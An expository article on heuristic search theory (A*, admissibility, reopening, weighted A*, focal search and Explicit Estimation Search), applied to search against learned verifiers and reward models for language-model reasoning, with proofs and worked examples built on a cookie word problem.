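# Heuristic search theory and the failures of search against learned verifiers

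## Search, heuristics and learned verifiers

Heuristic search is a family of artificial intelligence methods for finding a good solution when there are too many possibilities for a computer to examine one by one. A search program generates candidates, such as routes across a map, sequences of turns of a Rubik's Cube or written solutions to a mathematics problem. It chooses among them with an evaluator, a function that gives each candidate a number. The field dates from the 1960s. Researchers have proved that some of its algorithms always return the best solution and that others have bounded suboptimality, meaning that the solution they return is worse than the best one by at most a stated factor or amount.

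The proofs rest on assumptions about the evaluator. When people build an evaluator from knowledge of the problem, for instance by solving a simplified version of it exactly, they can often show that the assumptions hold. Many current systems instead use a learned verifier, a model trained on examples to score complete or partial candidates. Its score estimates the true reward, the quality the verifier is meant to measure, such as whether an answer is correct. The estimate will be wrong for some candidates, and a longer search has more chances to find a bad one that scores well. How far the guarantees of heuristic search theory can limit the effect of these errors depends largely on what the program uses the score for.

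### Guide and judge

A search program can use an evaluator as a guide, comparing its scores to choose which partial solution to work on next. It can also use the evaluator as a judge, to choose which finished candidate to return.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports results for a single evaluator, built from a language model, that can both guide a search and judge complete solutions. As a guide, the evaluator picked one of *k* sampled actions at every step of a task. On TauBench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 48.7 to 55.7 percent as *k* went from 1 to 9. As a judge, the evaluator picked among complete solutions, and accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 71.5 to 90.0 percent.

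Other systems use separate components to guide the search and to judge finished candidates. Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, search for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A language model called the Critic estimates the probability that a few more steps will complete each partial proof, and the search uses these estimates to decide where to work. Lean alone accepts or rejects a finished proof. With Claude Haiku 5.5, the system proved 86.9 percent of 244 competition theorems, against 71.7 percent for sampling five whole proofs per theorem. Lean serves as an exact final check, one that measures a finished candidate's correctness (or, in other problems, its true cost) without error. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the result of a programmatic check as "checked rather than predicted". In the setting of *Provable Test-Time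 Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, a learned model does the judging instead. The language model's own token probabilities steer the search, and a separate reward model scores only complete responses.

### States, costs and heuristics

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school math problems. One of them, slightly reworded, is short enough to use as an example for every method below. Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many does each person get? A correct solution takes three lines: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

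A state is a situation that the search can reach, here the lines written so far. The start state is a blank page and a goal state is a complete correct solution. Each step from one state to the next has a positive cost, say 1 per line, and the task is to find the cheapest path from start to goal. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A*, set out the standard quantities:

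- g(s) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to state s.
- h(s), the heuristic, is an estimate of the remaining cost from s to the goal.
- h*(s) is the exact remaining cost.
- f(s) = g(s) + h(s) is the estimated total cost of a path through s.

After the line "8 dozen", g is 1 and h* is 2. A heuristic value of 2 is exact and gives f = 3. A value of 1 is too low, and a value of 5 is too high and gives f = 6. If someone adds 4 and 2 and writes "6 dozen" instead, h* is infinite unless the rules allow corrections, because no continuation reaches the goal. An admissible heuristic never overestimates, so h(s) ≤ h*(s) at every state.

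A*, the best-known algorithm of the field, keeps a list of states generated but not yet expanded. It repeatedly takes the state with the lowest f, generates its successors and records any lower-cost paths it has found to them. It stops when the state it takes is a goal, and if the heuristic is admissible, it returns a lowest-cost path. An admissible heuristic must be zero at a goal (Stern, Kiesel et al., 2014, *Max Is More than Min*), so f there is just g, the sum of the real step costs. In classical heuristic search, then, the heuristic only guides the search, and solutions are judged by their measured cost, a safeguard that is missing when a search returns whatever a learned verifier scores highest.

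### Learned verifiers and how people train them

An outcome verifier, or outcome reward model, takes a complete solution and outputs the probability that it is correct. Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs on 100 sampled solutions to each training problem and labeled each solution only by its final answer. A solution that reached the right answer through two mistakes that cancel was therefore labeled correct.

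A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of a partial solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and a model was trained to predict the labels. Such labelling is expensive. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes a common substitute, which counts a step as correct if a language model can reach the right final answer from it within a fixed number of attempts. This changes what the label means, because a wrong step can pass if the model later repairs it.

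A value network predicts the outcome of a game from an unfinished position. The best-known example is the network in AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained the network on games the program played against itself. Training reduced the squared difference between the predicted outcome and the real one (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win).

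Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, applied the idea to written solutions. They labelled every beginning of a sampled solution by whether its final answer was correct, and showed that the prediction with the smallest squared error is then the probability that a solution with this beginning ends correctly. If ten sampled solutions start with "8 dozen" and seven of them reach the correct answer, 6, the best prediction for "8 dozen" is 0.7. They also draw a distinction that matters for search between PRMs, which assess the lines already written, and value models, which predict how the solution will end. The line "16 people make 8 pairs" is true but doesn't help solve the problem, so a PRM should score it highly, while a value model's score should be just the probability of still reaching 6.

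### Three search procedures

Best-of-N samples N complete solutions from the base model, the language model that supplies the candidates, and returns the one with the highest learned score. Suppose four solutions to the cookie problem end in 6, 5, 6 and 4.5, and the verifier scores them 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-4 returns 5, which is wrong because that solution counted a dozen cookies as ten.

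Beam search uses the verifier while the base model is still generating solutions. At each step the program scores K partial solutions, keeps the best b and samples K/b continuations of each. With K = 4 and b = 2, the first lines might be "8 dozen", "6 dozen", "24 cookies in a batch" and "20 cookies in a batch"; the program keeps two and never returns to the others. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes two ways to choose the final answer. The program can return the answer of the top-scoring solution, or it can use the verifier only to guide the search and take a majority vote among the surviving solutions.

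Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of partial solutions over many rounds and can return to a branch it has neglected. In each round the program walks down the tree to a promising state, adds a new state below it, estimates how that state will turn out (by playing on to the end or with a value network) and averages the estimate into every state along the walk. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, give the usual rule for the walk, which is to take the action *a* with the largest value of

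Q(s,a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) ).

Q(s,a) is the action's average result so far. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s,a) is the number of times the action has been tried there, and c sets how much weight rarely tried actions receive. Suppose after ten visits to the blank page, the line "8 dozen" has an average of 0.7 from seven tries and "24 cookies in a batch" has an average of 0.5 from three. With c = 1, the totals are about 1.27 and 1.38, so the program tries the second line next despite its lower average.

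### From cost to reward

Researchers in heuristic search minimize costs, while those working on verifiers maximize rewards. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a glossary that translates between the two vocabularies, in which the value of a state is the opposite of its cost. This change of sign turns overestimates into underestimates and vice versa, which makes it easy to misread a theorem from one field in the other.

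| | Heuristic search | Verifier-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | lowest total cost | highest total reward |
| Estimate of what remains | h | V = −h |
| Exact amount that remains | h* | V* = −h* |
| Too pessimistic about a state | h > h* (cost overestimated) | V < V* (value underestimated) |
| Too optimistic about a state | h < h* (cost underestimated) | V > V* (value overestimated) |
| Admissible | h ≤ h* everywhere | V ≥ V* everywhere |

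An admissible evaluator may thus be as optimistic as it likes about a bad state. It must never be pessimistic about a good one.

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, prove that multiplying the step costs by −1 and maximizing instead of minimizing does not change the best policies, for any objective that is linear in those costs. But an algorithm designed to minimize costs may still fail to find the best solution after this change. Stern and colleagues give the example of searching for the longest route through a graph. A route improves as it grows, so the first one to reach the goal may be far from the best. Their version of A* for rewards has to continue until no state on its open list has an f higher than the reward of the best solution found so far.

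Heuristic search adds costs along a path, but verifier scores are usually probabilities. Lightman and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct, so three steps at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.684. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of costs, 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.051, or about 0.38. A PRM's score for a partial solution then behaves like g, the cost of the path so far, and a value model's score behaves like h. Q* (2024) combines them for language models, with an aggregated utility of the steps taken in place of g and a learned estimate of future reward in place of h.

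A value model matches h less closely than the table suggests. The 0.7 for "8 dozen" is the probability that the base model, sampling as usual, ends correctly. The exact remaining cost h* is instead based on the best continuation, and since "8 dozen" has a correct continuation, the exact value of that state is 1. Even a value model that has learned its task perfectly therefore underestimates value, so it overestimates cost and is not admissible.

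### Three kinds of failure

The mildest failure is wasted computation. An overly optimistic score sends the search into dead ends, so it finds the right answer late or runs out of budget first. This can happen even with an admissible heuristic. *Iterative Budgeted Exponential Search* (2019) proves that every deterministic search algorithm has some problem with an admissible heuristic on which it expands exponentially more states than a better-informed search would need. A useful guide can reduce computation, as in *VERITAS*, where using the Critic to choose which theorems get a full search reduced it by 21 to 29 percent.

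A search can also discard good candidates. If the verifier scores "8 dozen" too low, beam search drops it, and accurate scores later cannot bring it back. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) distinguish this from bad luck in sampling. They call a partial solution valid if at least one of several sampled completions (4 on GSM8K, 16 on a harder set) reaches the right answer. They attribute a failure to selection if the base model produced valid partial solutions at some step but the search kept none of them, and to generation if the model produced none. A* deletes nothing, but it stops at the first goal it takes from its list, when a better path with too high an estimate may still be on the list.

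Lastly, a search can return a bad candidate, as best-of-4 did with its answer of 5. This happens only when the judge is wrong, and a larger search creates more chances for error. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall once they sampled more than 400 solutions per problem. An exact final check prevents this failure but not the other two. For example, the search in *VERITAS* drops partial proofs that the Critic rates as infeasible, so it can fail on a provable theorem because the proof never reaches Lean.

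## Why A* finds the best path, and what an error in the heuristic costs

A* returns a lowest-cost path even with a poor heuristic, as long as the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost. *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) introduced the algorithm and proved this. Almost the same proof bounds how far the returned path's cost can exceed the lowest when the heuristic does overestimate, as learned heuristics usually do at some states.

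### The algorithm and a small example

Hart and colleagues illustrate the method with a road map. The states are cities, the cost of a step is the length of a road, and h is the straight-line distance to the destination. No route can be shorter than the straight line, so h is admissible.

Besides the open list of states waiting to be expanded, the program keeps a closed list of states it has already expanded. For each state it also stores g and a pointer to the state before it on the cheapest path found so far. It then works as follows:

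1. Put the start state on the open list with g = 0.
2. Take the state with the lowest f = g + h from the open list, preferring a goal if there is a tie.
3. If this state is a goal, stop and follow the pointers back to the start to recover the path.
4. Otherwise move the state to the closed list and generate its successors. The cost of reaching a successor this way is the state's own g plus the cost of the step. Put new successors on the open list. If a successor is already on either list with a higher g, record the lower value and the new pointer, and if it was on the closed list, move it back to the open list.
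5. Go back to step 2.

Reopening a state means moving it from the closed list back to the open list. This matters because the first path A* finds to a state may not be the best one.

A graph with four states can show how errors in the heuristic affect A*. From the start S, a step to A costs 1 and a step to B costs 2. From A, a step to the goal G costs 3, and from B it costs 4. The path through A costs 4 and the path through B costs 6. The exact remaining costs are h*(A) = 3 and h*(B) = 4.

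With these exact values as the heuristic, A* expands S and gets f(A) = 1 + 3 = 4 and f(B) = 2 + 4 = 6. It then expands A, which puts G on the open list with g = 4. It selects G next and stops without expanding B.

Now suppose the heuristic greatly underestimates the distance from B to the goal and gives h(B) = 0. Then f(B) is only 2, so A* expands B first and puts G on the open list with g = 6. A program that stopped as soon as it generated a goal would return the worse path here. A* stops only when it takes a goal from the list, and A, with an f of 4, comes before G. Expanding A lowers g(G) to 4, and A* returns the best path after one unnecessary expansion.

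The search must also combine the heuristic with g. *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search* (Sakaue and Oki, 2022) describes greedy best-first search, which ranks open states by h alone and stops when it generates a goal. With h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 0, it goes straight through B and returns a path of cost 6, even though the heuristic is admissible.

### The proof

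Let C* be the cost of an optimal path, C the cost of the path that A* returns, and g*(v) the cost of the cheapest path from the start to v. If v lies on an optimal path, then g*(v) + h*(v) = C*.

The main step is a lemma from Hart and colleagues that, until A* selects a goal, every optimal path contains a state that is on the open list and has an exact g. At the beginning, that state is the start. Later, let u be the last closed state on the path with an exact g, and let v be the state after it. When A* expanded u, it found a route to v whose length is g*(u) plus the length of the step from u to v. That sum equals g*(v) because u and v are consecutive states on an optimal path, so g(v) is exact. Since u is the last closed state with an exact g, v cannot be closed, so it is on the open list.

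The lemma depends on reopening, because A* may have expanded u earlier, when g(u) was still too high. Reopening ensures that A* expands u again and updates v using the lower g(u). The lemma does not involve the heuristic, so it holds however bad the heuristic is.

For the open state v with its exact g,

f(v) = g*(v) + h(v) = C* + h(v) − h*(v).

When A* takes a goal, the goal's f is simply C, because h is zero there. A* always takes the state with the lowest f, so the goal's f cannot be higher than f(v):

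C ≤ C* + h(v) − h*(v).

If the heuristic is admissible, h(v) − h*(v) is zero or negative, so C ≤ C*. No path costs less than C*, so A* has found an optimal one.

We still need to show that A* stops. Hart and colleagues assume that every step costs at least some fixed δ > 0, so any state more than C*/δ steps from the start has a g above C*. With an admissible heuristic, the optimal path always has an open state with an f of at most C*, so A* never expands the more distant states. Within that distance, it can expand and reopen states only finitely many times.

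If the heuristic is not admissible, the inequality still holds for whichever state v of the optimal path happened to be open at the end. Nobody knows in advance which one that will be, so the general bound uses the worst case:

C − C* ≤ the largest value of h(v) − h*(v) on an optimal path.

Futuhi and Sturtevant prove this bound for A* with reopening, assuming the heuristic is zero at goals and finite wherever a goal is reachable. An infinite estimate makes the program treat a state as a dead end, and if that state lies on the only optimal path, the bound becomes infinite too. Discarding a state has the same effect, so the bound guarantees nothing about a beam search that drops the best partial solution.

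### What an overestimate costs

Suppose the heuristic overestimates the remaining cost from A, with h(A) = 7 instead of 3, and is exact for B, with h(B) = 4. Then f(A) = 8 and f(B) = 6. A* expands B, puts G on the open list with f(G) = 6, then selects G and returns the path of cost 6. It never expands A, so it misses the better path, which has cost 4. The overestimate at A is 4, so the bound allows a loss of up to 4, but the actual loss is 2.

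| h(A) | h(B) | States expanded | Cost returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (exact) | 4 (exact) | S, A | 4 |
| 3 (exact) | 0 (too low) | S, B, A | 4 |
| 7 (too high) | 4 (exact) | S, B | 6 |
| 7 (too high) | 7 (too high) | S, A | 4 |

In the last row the heuristic overestimates at both A and B, and A* finds the best path again. Only overestimates on the optimal path can make the result worse, and an overestimate elsewhere may cancel their effect. Even on the optimal path, small overestimates are harmless. A* can return the worse path in this graph only if 1 + h(A) is at least 6, which requires an overestimate of at least 2, the difference between the costs of the two solutions. The bound implies that, in any graph, A* still returns an optimal path if every overestimate on an optimal path is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best solution costs.

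This is an additive bound. *Design Decisions in Suboptimal Heuristic Search-Based Systems* (Valenzano, 2014) contrasts such bounds, C ≤ C* + γ, with the more common kind that limits C to a multiple of C*. Which is more useful depends on the cost of the best path. An extra cost of 4 doubles the total if the best path costs 4, but adds only 1 percent if it costs 400.

Research on faulty heuristics goes back at least to *The heuristic search under conditions of error* (1974). In *Generalized Best-First Search Strategies and the Optimality of A\**, Dechter and Pearl (1985) prove a stronger bound than the one above. They take the highest f along each solution path, call the lowest of these values M, and show that the cost of the returned solution is at most M. They credit Bagchi and Mahanti with a similar result for f = g + h. With h(A) = 7 and h(B) = 4, the highest f is 8 on the path through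 A and 6 on the path through B (the start can be ignored, since A* always expands it first). M is therefore 6, the cost of the path A* returns, whereas Futuhi and Sturtevant's bound is 8. On an optimal path, the highest f is C* plus the largest overestimate, so Futuhi and Sturtevant's bound follows from Dechter and Pearl's.

We can also use M to show that a particular inadmissible heuristic will rarely make A* return a path much costlier than the best one. Dechter and Pearl consider a binary tree of depth N in which each branch costs 1 or 0 at random. If branches that cost 1 are common enough, the cheapest path to the bottom of a deep tree very probably costs close to αN for some constant α. A natural heuristic is therefore α times the number of levels left, which overestimates when a run of zero-cost branches lies ahead. In the worst case M can be as high as N. But as the tree gets deeper,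 the probability that M exceeds C* by more than any chosen percentage falls to zero, so A* almost always returns a nearly optimal path.

No such analysis is available for most learned heuristics, so the bound is hard to use. The largest overestimate on an optimal path is unknown until someone has found such a path and its exact costs. A guarantee stated in advance requires a limit on the uniform error, the largest error at any state the search could reach, but testing a model on a sample of states measures its average error. A heuristic that is exact at 999,999 states out of a million and 4 too high at A has a tiny average error but still leads A* to the wrong path in the example. Training can make overestimates rarer, but the bound depends on the size of the largest one on the optimal path.

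### Searching without reopening

Reopening can add a very large number of expansions. Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer (2014), in *Worst-Case Solution Quality Analysis When Not Re-Expanding Nodes in Best-First Search*, cite a family of graphs on which the number of expansions A* needs with an admissible heuristic grows exponentially with the number of states. They also tested weighted A*, with an admissible heuristic multiplied by 10, on 35,360 route-finding problems where obstacles covered 40 percent of the map. With reopening, it made 3.28 times as many expansions as ordinary A*, and 91 percent of them were repeats. Without reopening, it made 0.30 times as many as ordinary A*.

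Without reopening, admissibility no longer guarantees an optimal path. In a new graph, the steps S–A and A–D each cost 1, D–G costs 2, and a direct step from S to D costs 3. The best path is S–A–D–G, with a cost of 4. The heuristic values are h(A) = 3, which is exact, and h(D) = 0, which is too low, so both are admissible. After expanding S, the program has f(A) = 4 and f(D) = 3, so it expands D and reaches G at a cost of 5. It then expands A and finds a path to D with a cost of 2. A* with reopening expands D again and returns the path of cost 4, while a program that doesn't reopen D returns the path of cost 5.

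The problem is that the heuristic falls from 3 to 0 over a step that costs only 1. A heuristic is consistent if it never falls by more than the cost of the step, so that h(u) ≤ c(u,v) + h(v), where c(u,v) is the cost of the step from u to v. Valenzano and colleagues define the inconsistency of a step as the amount by which this fails:

INC(u,v) = max( h(u) − h(v) − c(u,v), 0 ).

For the step from A to D it is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. They prove that without reopening, the excess cost is at most the total inconsistency along an optimal path v₀, v₁, …, vₖ, leaving out the first step:

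C − C* ≤ INC(v₁,v₂) + INC(v₂,v₃) + … + INC(vₖ₋₁,vₖ).

The first step doesn't count because the program always expands the start first, which computes the exact cost of reaching v₁. In the example, the bound is 2 and the loss is 1. Raising the cost of the direct step from 3 to just under 4 raises the loss to just under 2, so no tighter bound holds in general.

The proof again uses a state v on the optimal path that is open when the search ends. Without reopening, g(v) may be too high, so the excess cost is at most the error in g(v) plus the overestimate h(v) − h*(v). Valenzano and colleagues show that the inconsistencies before v bound the error in g(v), and those after v bound the overestimate. The second bound follows from adding up h(u) − h(w) − c(u,w) over the steps from v to the goal, where w is the state after u. The heuristic values in between cancel, which leaves h(v) − h*(v). With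 reopening, the error in g(v) is zero and only the overestimate remains.

So the loss depends on the largest single error when A* reopens nodes, but errors can add up when it doesn't. This matters for a model that makes small, irregular errors. For example, if an optimal path has 20 steps that cost 1 each, and the heuristic is alternately 0.5 too high and 0.5 too low, the excess cost with reopening is at most 0.5. Without reopening, the total inconsistency can be as much as 9.5.

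With an admissible heuristic, Valenzano and colleagues construct graphs with steps of cost 1 along the optimal path where, if C* is even, the search returns a path costing almost C*(C* + 2)/4. For C* = 6 this is nearly 12, or nearly twice the optimum, and the ratio grows with C*. The excess cost they measured in experiments was much smaller. In the route-finding problems with the heuristic multiplied by 10, solutions cost on average 18 percent more than the optimum without reopening and 12 percent more with it, while the inconsistency bound allowed 475 percent.

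### What the proof takes for granted

The proof tolerates almost any error in h, but it assumes that the program measures path costs exactly and recognizes a goal exactly.

Suppose a learned model supplies the step costs in the first graph and estimates the step from B to G at 1 when it really costs 4. Let h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 0, as before. A* expands B and reaches G with g = 3. Since f(A) is 4, it selects G next and returns the path through B, whose real cost is 6. The heuristic is admissible and the program followed the algorithm correctly, but it found the lowest-cost path under the wrong step costs. A search that uses a PRM's scores in place of g can make the same kind of error.

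An error in the goal test can do more damage. The graph could also contain a state X, one step from S at a cost of 1, that passes a learned goal test but is not a goal. If the program sets h to zero at every state that passes, f(X) is 1, so the program takes X immediately and returns a path that isn't a solution.

For written solutions, the goal test matters most. Two three-line answers to the cookie problem both have a path cost of 3, even if one ends in 6 and the other in 5, so the program has to rely on the goal test to recognize a correct answer. The search in *VERITAS* has an exact test because Lean checks the finished proof. With an exact test, the program can also safely set h to zero at goals, whatever the learned heuristic outputs there.

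Under Dechter and Pearl's theorem, f can be arbitrary on unfinished paths, but on finished paths it must increase whenever the true cost increases. The scores can therefore be distorted, as long as they put finished solutions in the right order. A learned verifier fails this condition if it ranks even one bad solution above a good one.

### Why optimism becomes dangerous when the judge is learned

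If the program has completed both paths in the first graph but cannot measure their costs, it can use a learned verifier to estimate the total cost of each and return the path with the lower estimate. Suppose the verifier correctly estimates 4 for the path through A, but estimates 3 for the path through B, whose true cost is 6. The program then returns the path through B, which costs 2 more than the path through A. When A* used an optimistic estimate of B to guide its search, the error resulted in one extra expansion.

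When the heuristic is a guide, A* corrects an estimate that is too low as it searches. A low h(B) leads A* to expand B, and each step it then takes replaces part of the estimate with a measured cost. By the time the path reaches G, none of the estimate is left and f is 6. An estimate that is too high may never be corrected, because a state with a high f may stay on the open list until the search ends. When the learned verifier is the judge, even a low estimate goes uncorrected, because the program returns the path without measuring anything further.

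A short calculation shows how the two kinds of error combine. Let Ĉ be the estimated cost of a finished path, p the path returned and p* the best path among the candidates. The program chose p because its estimate was the lowest, so Ĉ(p) ≤ Ĉ(p*). It follows that

C(p) − C(p*) ≤ [ C(p) − Ĉ(p) ] + [ Ĉ(p*) − C(p*) ].

The first bracket measures how much the judge overrates the path returned, and the second measures how much it underrates the best path. In the example they are 3 and 0, so the loss is at most 3. With an exact judge both brackets are zero, and the only remaining loss is the one A* can also suffer, when a pessimistic guide keeps the search from completing the best path. If a learned judge's estimates can be wrong by up to e in either direction, the loss can reach 2e even when the best path is among the candidates.

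With a learned verifier, then, optimism can cause bad choices as well as pessimism. If the verifier had put the path through A at 7 and the path through B at 6, pessimism about A would have produced the same bad choice. Optimism is usually the greater danger when there are many candidates and several of them are good, because overrating a single bad candidate can be enough to cause a bad choice, while pessimism alone causes one only if the verifier underrates all the good candidates. In the earlier best-of-4 example, one overrated wrong solution beat two correct ones.

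The extreme case is a heuristic that gives zero to every state. It is admissible, so A* will still find an optimal path, though it may have to expand a huge number of states first. A judge that gives every finished candidate the same score is useless, because the choice between them is arbitrary. The requirements conflict when one model does both jobs, since a guide should lean toward optimism so that the search does not pass over the best path, but a judge must not overrate a bad solution.

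## Using an unreliable heuristic inside a guaranteed bound

A search program can avoid the conflict between guiding the search and judging its results by using a different evaluator for each. In bounded-suboptimal search, the program chooses where to look next with a heuristic that has no proven properties and may be learned. It uses an admissible heuristic and the measured cost of finished paths to decide when it may stop, so the guaranteed bound holds however wrong the first heuristic is.

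People accept suboptimal paths because finding the best one often takes too long. A* must expand every state it can reach with an f below C*, and there can be very many of these even when the heuristic is almost perfect. *New Results in Bounded-Suboptimal Search* (Fickert, Gu and Ruml, 2022) describes the alternative, in which the user picks a factor w and the program must return, as quickly as it can, a path that costs at most w times C*.

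### Weighted A*

The simplest method is weighted A*, the algorithm in the reopening experiments above. Ira Pohl introduced it in 1970. It orders the open list by

f′(s) = g(s) + w · h(s), where h is admissible and w ≥ 1.

The extra weight on h makes the program favor states that look close to the goal over states it reached by short paths, so it usually finishes sooner.

The proof of the bound, which Ruml, in *Suboptimal Heuristic Search*, sets out in three lines, starts from the same lemma as the proof for A*. Some state v on an optimal path is open with an exact g when the program takes a goal, so the goal's f′, which is C, can't exceed f′(v):

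C ≤ g*(v) + w · h(v) ≤ w · (g*(v) + h(v)) ≤ w · C*.

The second step only multiplies g*(v) by a number that is at least 1. The third uses admissibility.

In the first graph of the previous section, the path through A costs 4 and the path through B costs 6. Suppose h(A) = 3 and h(B) = 1. With w = 2, f′ is 7 for A and 4 for B, so the program expands B, reaches G at a cost of 6 and stops. It misses the better path, but 6 is within the permitted maximum of 8.

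Weighted A* still uses one heuristic both to guide the search and to bound the solution cost, so it is poorly suited to a learned one. If h can be up to k times the true remaining cost, the same proof gives only C ≤ w · k · C*, and k is usually unknown for a trained model.

### Focal search

Judea Pearl and Jin Kim separated the two jobs in 1982. Let f_min be the lowest f on the open list, computed with an admissible h. The state v from the lemma is on that list, so f_min ≤ g*(v) + h(v) ≤ C*. Throughout the search, f_min is therefore a lower bound on the cost of the best path, even though the program hasn't found that path yet.

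Focal search keeps a second list, the focal list, of all open states with f ≤ w · f_min. The program may expand any state on this list, in any order. When it takes a goal from the list,

C = f(goal) ≤ w · f_min ≤ w · C*.

The proof doesn't depend on the order, so a neural network or a random number generator could supply it. Like the proof for A*, this one relies on reopening nodes.

Here is a step with a very bad guide. In the same graph, let w = 1.4, so the program may return a path that costs at most 5.6. The admissible heuristic gives 2 for both A and B, where the exact values are 3 and 4. The guide puts the remaining cost at 50 from A and 0 from B. After the program expands S, the open list looks like this:

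| Open state | g | h | f | Guide's estimate of remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The lowest f is 3, so the limit is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 and both states qualify. The guide ranks B first, so the program expands B and puts G on the open list with f = 6. The guide now ranks G ahead of A, but A is still open, so f_min is still 3 and G is over the limit. The program therefore has to expand A, which lowers the cost of G to 4, and it returns the best path. A* with the guide's estimates as its heuristic would have returned the path of cost 6.

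The guide's mistake wasted one expansion. With a looser bound, a bad guide can also make the returned path worse, up to the full tolerance but never beyond it. At w = 2, the limit after expanding B is 6, so G qualifies at once and the program returns the path of cost 6.

An error in h is more serious, because the guarantee depends entirely on h. If h(A) were 7 instead of 2, f(A) would be 8. With w = 1.4, f_min would rise to 6 after the program expanded B, and the program would accept G at a cost of 6, above the guaranteed limit of 5.6.

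*Learning Neural Priority Functions for Search-based Planning* tests a neural network as the guide in focal search, with w = 3. On a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, focal search expanded 36 percent as many states as A*, and its solution costs matched the optimum to within rounding. Weighted A* with the same bound and with reopening also expanded 36 percent as many, but its solutions cost 58 percent more than the optimum. For a ground robot planning its position and heading, focal search expanded 63 percent as many states as A*, while weighted A* expanded 92 percent as many and its paths cost 30 percent more. The same network without a focal list did equally well in both tests, so guaranteeing the bound barely affected performance. The expansion counts don't include the time it takes to run the network.

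### Explicit Estimation Search

Pearl and Kim ordered the focal list by the estimated number of steps to the goal. *Finding Acceptable Solutions Faster Using Inadmissible Information* (Thayer and Ruml, 2010) explains why this works badly in many problems. With an admissible heuristic, f tends to rise along a path, so the states nearest the goal tend to have the highest f on the focal list. When the program expands one of these states, its successors often have an f above the limit, so the focal list keeps emptying and the program has to go back to states near the start to refill it.

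Thayer and Ruml's own algorithm, Explicit Estimation Search (EES), combines three estimates. The admissible h gives f and f_min. A second estimate, ĥ, is the best available guess at the remaining cost and may be too high; it gives f̂ = g + ĥ. A third, d̂, is a guess at the number of steps left. To choose each expansion, the program works as follows:

1. Find f_min, the lowest f on the open list.
2. Find the open state with the lowest f̂, the one that looks cheapest.
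3. Among the open states whose f̂ is within a factor w of that lowest f̂, find the one with the lowest d̂. It looks closest to a goal.
4. If the closest-looking state has f̂ ≤ w · f_min, expand it.
5. Otherwise, if the cheapest-looking state has f̂ ≤ w · f_min, expand that.
6. Otherwise, expand the state with the lowest f.

The last rule is meant to raise f_min so that more promising states qualify later, even though the state it selects may be nowhere near a goal.

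The proof of the bound assumes that ĥ is never below h, which a program can ensure by using h wherever ĥ is lower. Any state that rule 4 or 5 selects then has f ≤ f̂ ≤ w · f_min, and for rule 6, f ≤ w · f_min is trivial.

Thayer and Ruml build ĥ during the search, without training data. With an exact heuristic, a state's f would equal the lowest f among its successors. With an admissible heuristic, f usually rises from a state to its best successor, and the average rise per step measures the heuristic's error. If the average rise is 0.2 and a state seems to be ten steps from the goal, the program adds 2 to h to get ĥ.

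They compared ten algorithms in six domains, among them robot navigation, a tile puzzle and the traveling salesman problem. Averaged over the domains at w = 1.5, weighted A* took 4.1 times as long as EES, and Pearl and Kim's version of focal search took 50.4 times as long. At w = 5, focal search took 0.6 times as long as EES. EES was not the fastest in any single domain, but it led on average because it never did very badly, while each of its rivals failed in at least one. Its weakest results came from the tile puzzle, where the ĥ it had learned during the search was very inaccurate and a handmade estimate worked better. The inaccuracy slowed the search, but the solutions stayed within the bound.

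Later work suggests that the particular rules of EES matter less than the separation of jobs. Hatem and Ruml note in *Simpler Bounded Suboptimal Search* that EES does more work per expansion than weighted A*, so it sometimes takes longer even when it expands fewer states. Fickert and colleagues dropped the rules. Their program alternates between three queues, sorted by f̂, by estimated steps to the goal and by f, and admits states to the first two only if f ≤ w · f_min. Ruml reports that on 1,652 planning problems with w = 1.5, it solved 1,025 within the time and memory limits, against 995 for weighted A* and 967 for EES. One plausible reason is that EES compares unreliable estimates to decide when to raise f_min, whereas the alternating program spends every third expansion on raising it.

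### What a verifier-guided search would need

In terms of reward, the same construction needs a proven optimistic bound U(s) for each partial candidate s and a true measurement R(x) of each finished candidate x. No complete solution reachable from s can have a true reward above U(s). Given both, a learned verifier may order the search in any way.

Let U_max be the highest U among the open partial candidates. The best solution is either already finished or extends one of them, so its reward is at most the larger of U_max and the best R measured so far. If rewards are positive, the program can stop as soon as the best finished candidate has R(x) ≥ U_max / w, because no solution can then be more than w times as good. The guarantee fails if the program discards partial candidates, as beam search does, or closes one after sampling only a few of its continuations, because the best continuation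 may not be among them.

A useful U hardly exists for written solutions. Someone who has written "6 dozen" in the cookie problem can still write "no, 8 dozen" on the next line, so the only proven bound on the reward is 1 for every beginning.

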